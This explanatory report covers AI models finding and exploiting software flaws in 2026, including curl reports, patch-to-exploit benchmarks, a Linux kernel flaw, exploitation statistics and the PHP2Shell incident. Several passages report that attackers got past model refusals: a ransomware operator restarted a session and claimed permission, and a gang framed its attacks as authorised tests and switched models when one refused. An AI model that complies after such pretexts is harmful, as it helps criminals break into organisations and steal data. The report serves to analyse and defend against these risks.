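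Anthropic's later work on curl was more valuable. On 15 September Luna Tong, a researcher there, reported one of the worst flaws in curl in years, which she found with Anthropic's new OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects. In rare conditions, a malicious server could take over a machine that was uploading data to it. Curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and cut two weeks from its release schedule, but the patch did not come out until 14 October, 29 days after the report. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* and his posts from around the same time explain that the team did not want to introduce new mistakes by rushing, and used the time to fix 21 lesser flaws too.

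In late October curl enrolled in the scanner, and on 5 November a single e-mail brought 45 reports of flaws. The maintainers judged five to be real flaws, all minor, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. Someone had to check every report, and eleven of the bugs still needed fixing when Stenberg wrote. VulnCheck objects that the scanner moves the checking from Anthropic's contractors to the maintainers. The curl maintainers had chosen to enroll, but Stenberg said they might reconsider if the findings stayed so trivial.

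According to Stenberg, a large volume of mostly accurate reports wore his team out, while invented flaws had practically disappeared since the spring. The maintainers accepted no reports in July. From 26 October, they required people to file reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them and write the patch. Only more serious flaws stay private. Stenberg accepted that public filing gives attackers a slightly longer window, but saw no other way to cope.

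Curl's team deliberately gave up some secrecy because it decided that extra helpers would benefit its users more than keeping minor flaws private for a few weeks. The private period under coordinated disclosure does little for maintainers who are too busy to use it.

Paying for AI use helps only partly. In August Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Credits can pay for a model to draft patches, and some of the drafts curl received were almost exactly right. But more often a maintainer had to read a very long report and write the fix.

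A patch that fixes a flaw can also break something else. Suppose the maker of Cabinet, the invented document server, repairs its access check by rejecting every name longer than 200 characters. The thief can no longer reach the payroll file, but an office with long folder names can't open its own documents. The maker has to discover this before release, or customers will start putting off its updates. Some software has no one to repair it, and some runs on equipment its owner can't change. Many medical devices and industrial controllers accept only the manufacturer's software, or can be taken out of service only on fixed dates.

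### How a patch gives the flaw away

A patch exposes the flaw it repairs to anyone who compares the old code with the new. If Cabinet's update adds one line that checks long names, the change shows where the mistake was and how to trigger it.

In 2008 David Brumley and three colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that a computer could do much of the work of turning a patch into an exploit. Their method found the checks that a patch had added and calculated an input that would fail one of them. The old version, which lacked the check, would accept that input. They produced exploits for five Microsoft programs this way. For Cabinet, the input would be a request with a name of 201 characters. That request triggers the mistake, but a thief would also need the padding trick to make use of it, and working that out used to take a specialist.

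Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how far Anthropic's models could get toward a working exploit from patches alone. For Firefox, they chose 18 security fixes to the part that runs web pages' scripts. Each model received the public code change without Mozilla's test for triggering the flaw. The model first had to crash the old version but not the new one, and then read a secret from a file that a script should never reach. For Windows, whose source code is private, the models worked from the compiled programs before and after 21 patches to the kernel. A full exploit had to turn an ordinary user's account into one with complete control.

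| Model | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. The model caused its first Windows crash in 31 minutes, which Axios probably reported as the time to write an exploit. It caused crashes with 13 of the 14 Windows flaws that Microsoft had rated as unlikely or less likely to be exploited.

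The Firefox tests used the script engine on its own, so an attacker would still need a way out of the browser's sandbox. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards on its public models. Even so, Xiao and colleagues' results make it hard to see how ordinary update schedules can keep up. The fixes had been visible in Mozilla's public code for a median of 19 days before Mozilla released them. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly. Microsoft's automatic service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines and forces a restart only on day 11. That would have been fast enough in 2017, when attackers released WannaCry 59 days after Microsoft's patch.

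In the spring, restricting Mythos Preview kept most of the ability to turn patches into exploits from attackers, since Opus 4.8 turned far fewer patches into exploits. Epoch AI's Firefox exploits showed that this changed with GLM-5.3.

The 271 fixes Mozilla made during the head start protect people whose browsers have updated, but each one also turned an obscure flaw into an N-day, a publicly known flaw that attackers can use against people whose browsers have not. Rescorla raised this objection to finding flaws years ago, and it becomes stronger as exploits become easier to produce.

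A flaw in Rejetto HFS, a small program for sharing files from one's own computer, shows the risk in less prominent software. The program generated the secret key that protects its login sessions with a predictable random-number generator, so a stranger could work out the key and log in as administrator. VulnCheck's *Rejetto HFS session forgery via predictable signing key* credits the discovery to Zach Hanley of the security firm Horizon3.ai, working with Claude and Anthropic. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-61500* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives 13 July as the date the flaw became public. Version 3.2.1 fixes it. By November, VulnCheck listed it as one of two flaws credited to Anthropic that attackers had used.

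Patches don't protect business equipment until they are installed. Attackers broke into Fortinet's FortiSandbox, a device that opens suspicious files in isolation, through three flaws. Patches for two of them had been available since April. SC Media's *Three critical FortiSandbox bugs rated 9.8 actively exploited* quotes a security engineer who called this a patching gap, not "a fresh threat".

### A kernel flaw fixed upstream first

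Most people get the Linux kernel through distributions such as Ubuntu and Red Hat, which maintain their own versions of it. A fix goes into the main kernel first, and each distribution then copies it into its own version. In October 2026 this took weeks for a flaw that had been in the kernel since version 4.4 and let an outsider attack a server without logging in. Marcus Hutchins saw people scanning the internet for this flaw.

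| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 October | Developers commit the repair, a change of four lines, to the main kernel |
| 15 October | The kernel's security team publishes the flaw |
| 27 October | Anthropic announces that an unreleased model has written a working exploit |
| 29 October | Ubuntu still lists its main supported versions as vulnerable |
| 1 November | Red Hat releases patches for its main versions |

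The code change had been public for 27 days before Red Hat's customers could install a patch, based on the commit date in TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-98432*. When Red Hat released its patch, Ubuntu was still testing its own on more than 2,000 kinds of certified servers and devices. Mynavi News' *Linuxカーネルに重大な脆弱性、遠隔攻撃の恐れ* (2026) gives Ubuntu's status on 29 October. Ubuntu's *Fixes available in -proposed pocket for CVE-2026-98432* offered the test version to users who didn't want to wait, but patches for three older releases were still pending. Users of those releases can get the patches only through a subscription, which is free for up to five machines. Ubuntu later patched its newer releases.

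In Anthropic's experiment, the attack took control of a server in 53 minutes. IT-Administrator's *Kernel-Lücke* explains that the attack relied on precise timing, but a failed attempt only broke the connection, so the attacker could retry without limit. Anthropic withheld the exploit, and nobody has published another. Anthropic did say that its exploit worked through Multipath TCP, a feature that lets one connection use several network paths. Hackaday reported that Hutchins found about 2.1 million web servers that accepted such connections.

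If Anthropic had waited for Ubuntu and Red Hat to release patches before announcing the exploit, attackers would not have had that clue, but they could still have read the repair, which was already public. The announcement also gave administrators a reason to act in the days before they had a patch to install.

### Defences that do not wait for a patch

Those administrators could still block the attack at the network. The flaw involved connection requests that carry IP options, a part of the internet's addressing system that almost no legitimate traffic uses. Red Hat published a firewall rule that discards these requests. The rule protects a machine whose kernel still contains the flaw, but it may disrupt unusual systems, and on Red Hat's OpenShift platform it doesn't filter traffic between containers. Red Hat stressed that the rule did not replace the update.

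Switching off the vulnerable feature is riskier, because it depends on knowing which feature to disable. Many people advised administrators to disable Multipath TCP. Ubuntu pointed out that this advice rested only on Anthropic's description of its exploit, and that another exploit might not need Multipath TCP because the mistake was in the handling of ordinary connections. Anyone who disabled it also had to restart the programs already using it. The method worked better for Dirty Frag, a group of kernel flaws made public in May. Linuxfabrik's *Kernel Vulnerability 'Dirty Frag' (CVE-2026-43284)* advised blocking the parts of the kernel that handle IPsec, a system for encrypted connections, on machines that did not use it. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-003* (2026) offered similar settings while the company rushed to release patches.

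A company can also take the system offline. In mid-July Progress Software told customers of its ShareFile service to immediately shut down the Windows servers that stored their files. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) reported that the company cited a credible outside threat but did not explain it. The cause was an unknown flaw that let someone with an administrator's account read and write files at will. Xakep's *В Progress рассказали об уязвимости, из-за которой пришлось отключить серверы ShareFile* (2026) reported that Progress wrote patches, let customers reconnect after installing them, and withheld the technical details for about two weeks. Withholding the details hid less than it seemed to, because anyone who obtained the patch could compare it with the old version. Progress found no sign that anyone had broken in. Its customers lost the use of their servers for some days, which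 a hospital or a power company might not be able to accept.

Isolation is easier when designers plan for it. FortiSandbox should never have been reachable from the internet, and in a well-built network only a few staff can reach its controls. Anthropic noted that Firefox's sandbox would have contained the two exploits that Opus 4.6 wrote, though attackers sometimes find a way out, as GLM-5.3 later did. Multi-factor logins and good activity logs also help against undiscovered flaws.

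The most lasting remedy is to remove whole classes of mistake. The kernel flaw and curl's serious flaw were both use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most such errors, and Xiao and colleagues recommend moving critical parts of software to them. Stenberg agrees that such a language could probably have prevented curl's flaw. But he calls rewriting nearly thirty years of work "a monstrous undertaking" that would bring new problems, and his team intends to keep improving the existing code.

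## Whether attackers use the flaws that tools can find

Attackers will probably never use most of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog, because they have always ignored the great majority of flaws open to them. They may ignore them because they already have more ways into systems than they can use. In that case, a tool that finds thousands more flaws changes little, so restricting it protects people less than it seems to, and releasing it does less harm. But attackers may also ignore most flaws because exploits are hard to build, in which case a model that builds them overnight could change a great deal.

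### The count of exploited flaws

VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The evidence may be an announcement by the product's maker, a researcher's post or an attack on a vulnerable machine that VulnCheck runs as bait. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 additions between January and June. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. The list gained 1.4 flaws for every 100 published, down from a peak of 2.7 in late 2023.

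Garrity also identified 1,061 published flaws that were found with the help of AI. Of these, 14, or 1.3%, were confirmed to have been exploited, about the same rate as for all flaws. For the 442 flaws that VulnCheck had credited to Anthropic by November, the rate was 0.45%. He concluded that flaws found with AI are no more likely to be exploited than others, and that the danger had been real but modest.

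When attackers do use a flaw, they seem to start sooner. The median time from disclosure to first confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Garrity said on the podcast Open Source Security that attackers were probably moving faster, but that better detection might also explain the change. Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, in line with 2024 and 2025.

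Attackers move much faster once someone publishes code that demonstrates an attack. For flaws with such code, 88% of the exploitation that CrowdStrike saw took place within 48 hours of the code's release, according to the security firm's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026). Much of the 80 days may therefore be the wait for a working exploit, and a model like Mythos Preview shortens that wait.

### What the count misses

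Defenders found and published the 1,061 flaws. An attacker who finds a flaw with an AI model doesn't report it or credit the model, so Garrity's 1.3% cannot measure how often attackers use flaws they find this way. Restricting a model is mainly meant to prevent attacks that use such flaws.

Zero-day attacks reach the list only after somebody notices them, which can take years. The NSA, for example, used EternalBlue for more than five years. VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware were discovered because attackers were already using them. Spies' zero-days probably stay off the list for longer, because ransomware gangs have to reveal their attacks to get paid and spies don't.

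The list also gives every flaw the same weight, though a small share of flaws can cause a large share of the damage. As Garrity pointed out, a government may have used one flaw once, while criminals used another to take over hundreds of thousands of machines. According to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*, 31% of the more than 22,000 breaches in Verizon's 2026 report began with an exploited flaw.

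Attackers return to the same widely used products rather than choosing flaws at random. A third of the additions in early 2026 were in systems for managing websites. A tool that doubled the supply of flaws might leave the number exploited near 500 but let attackers choose more useful ones.

### GLM-5.3 as a natural experiment

Since 25 August 2026, anyone has been able to download a model that builds exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview, so some predictions from April can now be checked. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos", and Anthropic warned that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe".

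Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, collected these predictions in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) to explain a claim he had made a few weeks earlier. He had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration rather than a new level of risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed.

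That evidence is only indirectly relevant to an April release of Mythos Preview. Mozilla and other partners had spent 20 weeks using the model to repair their software by the time GLM-5.3 came out, but an April release would have given it to attackers before any of those repairs. The difference may be smaller for open-source programs, since even by November maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws Anthropic had found in them.

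The period was also short. When Lambert wrote again on 30 October, GLM-5.3 had been out for 66 days, less than the median time attackers took to start using a published flaw. We also can't observe what would have happened without GLM-5.3. Closed models improved over the same months, and researchers used them to find the PHP flaws that alarmed website owners in October, so even if attacks rose that autumn, the open-weight model may not have been the cause.

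By then some people were calling the month "Black October". Lambert still largely stood by his argument, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also thought he should have given more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted instability but not catastrophe. He maintained that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit that GLM-5.3 built for Epoch AI, for example, a criminal must still get victims to visit a prepared web page.

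Anthropic was more pessimistic. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed the model's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and judged that the model significantly increased what malicious actors could do. They tested what attackers could do with the model, while Lambert was asking what attackers had done.

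Attackers' own records would be the best way to tell whether exploit-finding models have no effect on attacks or have not had one yet. Lambert's case would be much stronger if investigators found gangs running GLM-5.3 and still attacking the same old flaws. If the gangs are still using last year's models, it is too early to say.

VulnCheck's counts could also help. In the first half of 2026, attackers had used 23% of the newly listed flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. That share should rise if attackers start finding zero-days with open-weight models. If they mainly use the models to turn patches into exploits, the number of flaws attacked within 31 days should rise above about 200, with the increase especially in browser and kernel flaws that used to require a specialist. Flat counts would be weaker evidence that attackers aren't doing either, because defenders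 may also be patching faster.

### Attacks in which AI models helped

Investigators have documented attacks in which AI models carried out some of the steps. None of these attacks is known to have involved a restricted model.

| Attack or attackers | Models | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|
| Planned mass attack with a zero-day, disclosed in May | Unidentified, probably not Gemini | Unknown |
| Ransomware operator, June | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No |
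| Four criminal groups, May to August | Claude and DeepSeek, mostly older versions | Apparently not |
| Campaign against Latin American banks, reported in October | Claude Opus and Sonnet, Grok, Kimi | Apparently not |
| exploit_agent, reported in November | Several, unnamed | Unknown |

This pattern may exist because attackers do not need the restricted models, or because the restriction prevents attackers from getting them.

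The zero-day case comes closest to what Anthropic feared. On 11 May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the group believed criminals had developed with AI. It let an attacker who already had a valid password bypass the second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

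Google inferred that AI was used because the exploit contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. These clues are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. Google was highly confident that a model did both, partly because the flaw was a faulty assumption in the program's logic, which language models are good at spotting and older automated tools tend to miss.

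The security firm Straiker drew on the attackers' own systems for its October report on CyberCartel, a group that used AI against more than 400 financial institutions in Latin America. Grok gathered information about the targets, four agents running on Claude Opus and Sonnet looked for the best way to attack, and another Claude model directed the operation, according to SBS News' *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹*. The group told the models that the work was an academic or authorised test. If Claude refused, the system switched to Kimi, and if Kimi also refused, it used attack code the group had already written. The group does not seem to have used Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*.

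Not all of the 400 targeted institutions were victims, and DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı* points out that Straiker did not say how many the group broke into or how much money it took. A copied database held 4,493 records, including e-mail addresses, account numbers and passwords, and the researchers recorded over 200 flaws in the targets' systems, some of them previously undocumented. Straiker sells protection against attacks by AI agents, but the news site The Information confirmed that it had seen data stolen from one institution.

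NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike* reports that the four groups CrowdStrike studied used no new techniques or unknown flaws, only common weaknesses that their targets had not fixed. Two of the groups had little technical skill and still broke into several targets.

Google's reports suggest that this is changing. In September, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). On 16 November it described exploit_agent, a program it had found on an exposed server. The program compares code from before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, then writes and runs an exploit without human help. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* reports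 that the program's operators were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and that Google had not seen AI carry out every stage of an intrusion by itself.

The same November report covered attacks on PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. Four days after two of its flaws became public, attackers were apparently using language models to write and test exploits and choose targets, according to Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026). Both the French and the PaperCut attackers targeted N-days. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly "are still going after known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale.

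### What else holds attackers back

A working exploit gets a criminal into a system. The criminal must then find something valuable there, turn it into money and avoid arrest, and must repeat much of that work for each victim.

Suppose a gang has a free exploit for Cabinet, the invented document server. Attacking one small office takes 40 hours of searching its network, stealing its files and negotiating a ransom. If the gang values its time at $50 an hour, each attack costs $2,000. If one office in ten pays a $10,000 ransom, the average attack brings in $1,000, so the gang will leave small offices alone, however many flaws Cabinet has. But if an AI agent cuts the work to four hours, each attack costs $200, and every small office running Cabinet becomes worth attacking.

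Attackers are already using publicly available models for some of this work. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Sonnet 4.6 during break-ins at six organisations in June. At one, the operator asked which databases mattered most, and Claude ranked them, pointing to the live production database and the store of client documents. In another break-in, Claude refused to continue but complied after the operator started a new session and claimed to have permission.

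Models can do less to help attackers turn stolen data into cash. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects adapted open-weight models to run confidence scams with very little human supervision, building a relationship with each victim over weeks. A model could also draft ransom demands and negotiate. But moving stolen money still requires bank accounts or cryptocurrency exchanges, and often people willing to collect it, and a better exploit doesn't provide any of those.

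AI-driven attacks may even raise the risk of arrest, because they can generate heavy traffic and leave recognisable traces in code. Google says this makes some of them easier to detect. At the Australian energy company that the ransomware operator attacked, Claude changed the firewall's settings and the firewall went offline, which was likely to alert the staff. All four groups that CrowdStrike described left their AI systems open on the web, where researchers could examine them.

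Attackers do avoid one form of monitoring when they use an open-weight model. Anthropic could revoke the credential that CyberCartel was using for Claude, but no provider monitors a model that runs on the criminal's own computers.

Google calls the price of premium models and powerful hardware one of the main barriers for attackers. Many attackers get around this by stealing access. One server that Google found held more than 23,800 stolen keys and other secrets, some of them for AI services. Attackers who use open-weight models avoid the developer's fee but still have to pay for hardware.

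Restricting exploit-building models barely affects the labour that limits how many victims a gang can handle, since Sonnet 4.6 could already do part of it. As that labour gets cheaper, however, gangs will be able to attack more organisations than their existing exploits can reach. New exploits would then be worth more to them than in the first half of 2026, when attackers left nearly 99% of the AI-found flaws unexploited.

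## The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, governments and companies feared that attackers would use two flaws in PHP that researchers had learned to exploit with the help of AI models. PHP is a programming language that web servers use to build pages when visitors request them. About 70% of websites whose server language is known use it, including Wikipedia and every site built with WordPress. The flaws were in PHP itself, so a site could be vulnerable even if its own code had no mistakes. An attacker could use the flaws to run commands on the server without a password. People called the pair PHP2Shell, after the shell, the program through which a user gives a computer commands.

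### What went wrong inside PHP

A process on the server, called a worker, handles visitors' requests one after another, and each request may use only so much memory. If a request needs more, PHP abandons it, cleans up and moves on to the next. *php2shell*, a post by OVHcloud, which hosts more than six million websites, traces both flaws to this interruption. In the first, memory runs out while PHP is still preparing a request, and the cleanup code treats half-built data as finished. In the second, the cleanup can miss something, and the next request then uses what was left behind.

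The problem resembles a mix-up in a warehouse where a clerk writes disposal slips on reused paper. An alarm sends the clerk home just after taking a slip and before writing the new crate's number on it. The cleaner reads the old number and throws out the wrong crate. In PHP, this kind of mistake usually just causes a crash. But someone who could control the old number could choose which crate the cleaner threw out. Taking control of a whole server from there requires many more steps, and for years nobody is known to have managed it.

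### Two years without a repair

People had seen parts of the problem long before. According to OKDiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026), the researcher Stefan Esser found a remote attack involving PHP's memory limit in 2004, and a user filed a bug report in 2020 about long variables that exhausted the memory. PHP commissioned an outside security audit in 2024. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), which draws on the PHP Foundation's post-mortem, a contract developer noticed signs of the first flaw while fixing the problems the auditors had found.

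The maintainers couldn't see how anyone would attack through the flaw, so they dealt with clearer problems first. They also couldn't agree on a fix, because each proposal had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs, making servers easier to overload or forcing outside developers to change their extensions. The foundation, which pays for much of the work on PHP, wanted consensus but didn't get it. It later called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the security team's decision-making and its lack of resources, as the Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026) reported. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time.

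So for two years the maintainers knew roughly where the flaw was, and only the lack of an exploit protected users. Their judgement that the flaw was impractical to exploit was reasonable in 2024. The security firm Wiz, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), said building an exploit was "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". But AI models got better at this work, and the maintainers' judgement went unrevised until somebody applied the new models to PHP. Other software makers presumably also have lists of bugs they once dismissed as impractical to exploit.

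### Three finds in August

OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme gives access to its models to people who look for flaws in open-source software. Calif, a Californian security firm, began auditing PHP under the programme on 30 July 2026, at the foundation's request. Calif says its researcher Ryan Austin had found several routes of attack by 1 August. The firm reported the first flaw on 11 August and sent a working demonstration three days later. OpenAI's own researchers also reported the same underlying cause on 11 August.

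Wiz, which Google owns, found the problem by accident. Its researcher Sagi Tzadik had asked an AI agent to check whether a known WordPress weakness could be used against Drupal, another system for building websites. After eight hours the agent reported that the attempt had failed but that it had found a problem in PHP. Tzadik at first assumed the model was mistaken, according to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, a summary of a TIME article. Wiz reported its findings to PHP on 24 August, 13 days after Calif did.

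Nobody reported a way to exploit the weakness for two years, and then three parties did so within two weeks. This is far faster than the yearly rates of rediscovery that researchers measured in 2017, but the finds were not fully independent. Calif and OpenAI were both using OpenAI's models in a project that PHP had invited. Wiz's find is better evidence of independent rediscovery because Tzadik wasn't looking for flaws in PHP, although Wiz used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as well as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. One case also isn't enough to estimate a rate, and a flaw that several strong teams find at once is more likely to become famous than one that only a single researcher finds.

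The finders disagree about how much the models mattered. Austin told reporters that he had used no models or tools that others couldn't get, and that the key was knowing the history of PHP's flaws. Tzadik said that the bug had gone unrepaired because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one", according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. GPT-5.6 Sol was on general sale, but OpenAI screens ordinary customers' requests, and Calif was a partner in the programme. If Austin is right, a criminal with the same expertise and a way round the screening could have done the same work.

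Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) raises the possibility that the flaws were effectively harmless without AI. If they were, withholding exploit-building models would have protected PHP's users, but only until attackers got a model that could exploit the flaws. OpenAI says that, as far as it knows, AI found the flaws before attackers did, but it has published nothing that would let outsiders check this.

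### Ten weeks of private repair

The repair required major changes to PHP's engine. About 15 people took part, communicating almost daily for several weeks. Wiz and Calif, which are competitors, cooperated without a contract. On 18 September OpenAI reported another route of attack. From July the maintainers also had to deal with more than 100 reports from other people that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. They planned to release the patch on 22 October, 72 days after Calif's first report and within the traditional 90 days.

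As the date approached, more people had to know about the flaws. Linux distributions and hosting companies needed the patch early to prepare their own versions, Cloudflare needed enough detail to write firewall rules, and OpenAI warned American government agencies. Any of them could leak the secret, as Kerckhoffs had feared would happen when too many officers knew one.

On 17 October, four days before the patch came out, someone tried to exploit the flaws on one of the decoy servers that Amazon runs to study attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that the attempt came through a commercial anonymising network, which led Amazon to suspect a malicious attacker. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the exploit. The attempt doesn't show that anyone broke into a real website, and the foundation's director, Elizabeth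 Barron, said nobody had reported any exploitation before the fix.

All the known leaks happened on 20 October or later, so none explains the attempt, as Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* points out. Someone who had the details may have passed them on, or an intruder may have stolen them. The attacker may also have found the flaws independently, with or without an AI model; there is no evidence either way.

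If the secret leaked, the finders and maintainers told too many people, or told them too early. If the attacker found the flaws independently, PHP's users were already in danger while the maintainers worked, and a faster repair would have been safer. Independent discovery would also weaken Rescorla's case for leaving flaws unreported, because silence would not have kept this one from attackers.

### The leak

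The remaining secrecy ended within a day. The times below are in UTC and come from Amazon and from Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, which shows the foundation's timeline alongside the web traffic that Fastly handles.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers start to circulate on forums and social media, without technical details |
| 19:30 | PHP announces that a patch is coming and moves it forward by a day |
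| About 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit working; it deletes the video, but copies spread |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Someone tries an exploit on Amazon's decoy servers, and more attempts follow |
| 07:41 | Chainguard, a security firm that had received the patch in advance, publishes software containing it |
| 14:00 | PHP releases the patch |

The foundation criticised Chainguard for letting attackers study the fix before most users could install it, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). That was a risk, but the attempts on Amazon's decoys had begun more than five hours earlier, about 11 hours after the reference numbers surfaced. Amazon could not tell whether those attempts would have worked on real systems.

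Fastly counted more than 100 internet addresses that had used tools named after PHP2Shell before the patch was released. Many of those tools were probably harmless. In about a third of the traffic from such tools through midday on 22 October, the senders claimed a defensive purpose, such as checking whether a server had the patch.

### Millions of attempts and 24 firewalls

Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider taking offline any system they couldn't fix at once. The British government took 32 of its services offline, largely as a precaution, and Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its own guidance, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons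 for IT leaders*.

Very few of the attempts seem to have succeeded. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, but he had deliberately set them up to favour the attacker. Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency. On 26 October, the head of threat intelligence at the security firm watchTowr said the answer to whether reliable, indiscriminate exploitation was happening was "a firm 'No'" (SC Media, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

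The worst confirmed case, which came to light at about the same time, involved Palo Alto's own products. Administrators control its firewalls through a web page that runs on PHP. The security firm Dream found that attackers, probably linked to China, had compiled a list of 19,000 such firewalls connected to the internet and picked 240 vulnerable ones in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. They took over 24 of them and an internal management server. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and the attackers stole login credentials from it. Palo Alto's researchers verified the findings.

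The attackers prepared by obtaining the firewall's software, decrypting it, working out how nine versions of it arranged their memory and testing their exploit in a laboratory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell*. Even so, only about 10% of their attempts succeeded.

PHP2Shell alone gave attackers only limited control of a Palo Alto firewall, so they used Fragnesia, a Linux kernel flaw that had been public since May, to get full control. Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks* reports that Palo Alto released its fix for Fragnesia on 25 November, about six months after the flaw became public. The company said that nobody could reach Fragnesia on its firewalls without first exploiting PHP2Shell. That may explain the delay, but the unpatched flaw became serious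 once attackers could exploit PHP2Shell.

Dream found Claude Code on the attackers' systems, along with attack software set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi, according to Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*. Dream had no direct evidence that any of these tools wrote the exploit. Nothing suggests that the attackers had Mythos or another restricted model.

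### Which models could adapt the exploit

An exploit built for one PHP server rarely works on another because it depends on the server's memory layout, which varies with the version of PHP and the surrounding software. Many systems also randomize this layout each time a program starts. A security director quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) said most public exploits did not work reliably on real systems.

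Hacktron, where Pedhapati and colleagues work, suspected that this explained part of the quiet. If adapting the exploit takes one of the strongest models, and attackers mostly have open-weight ones, few attacks will succeed. Hacktron tested the idea in *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, giving five models the same working exploit and asking each to adapt it to another server, which ran MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Each model had its own copy of the target and could reach it only over the web, as an outside attacker would. To succeed, it had to retrieve a particular file.

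| Model | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (restricted) | Succeeded | 3 hours 28 minutes | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Succeeded | 6 hours 10 minutes | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | Failed | Over 20 hours | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | Failed | Over 20 hours | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Failed | Over 18 hours | $120 |

GLM-5.3 came closest. It got the exploit to work on a local copy of the server but not on the remote target. The other two never completed the first stage, which is to make the server reveal part of its memory.

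Each model had only one result on one target, so chance could have affected the outcome. If each open-weight model had a one-in-five chance of success, all three would still fail about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). But if all five models were equally able, this exact split would occur in at most 3.5% of such tests, so the difference between the two groups is probably real. Its size is much less certain. Hacktron has an interest in the result because it sells security testing that uses AI, though it says it has seen the same gap in its own work on other difficult flaws.

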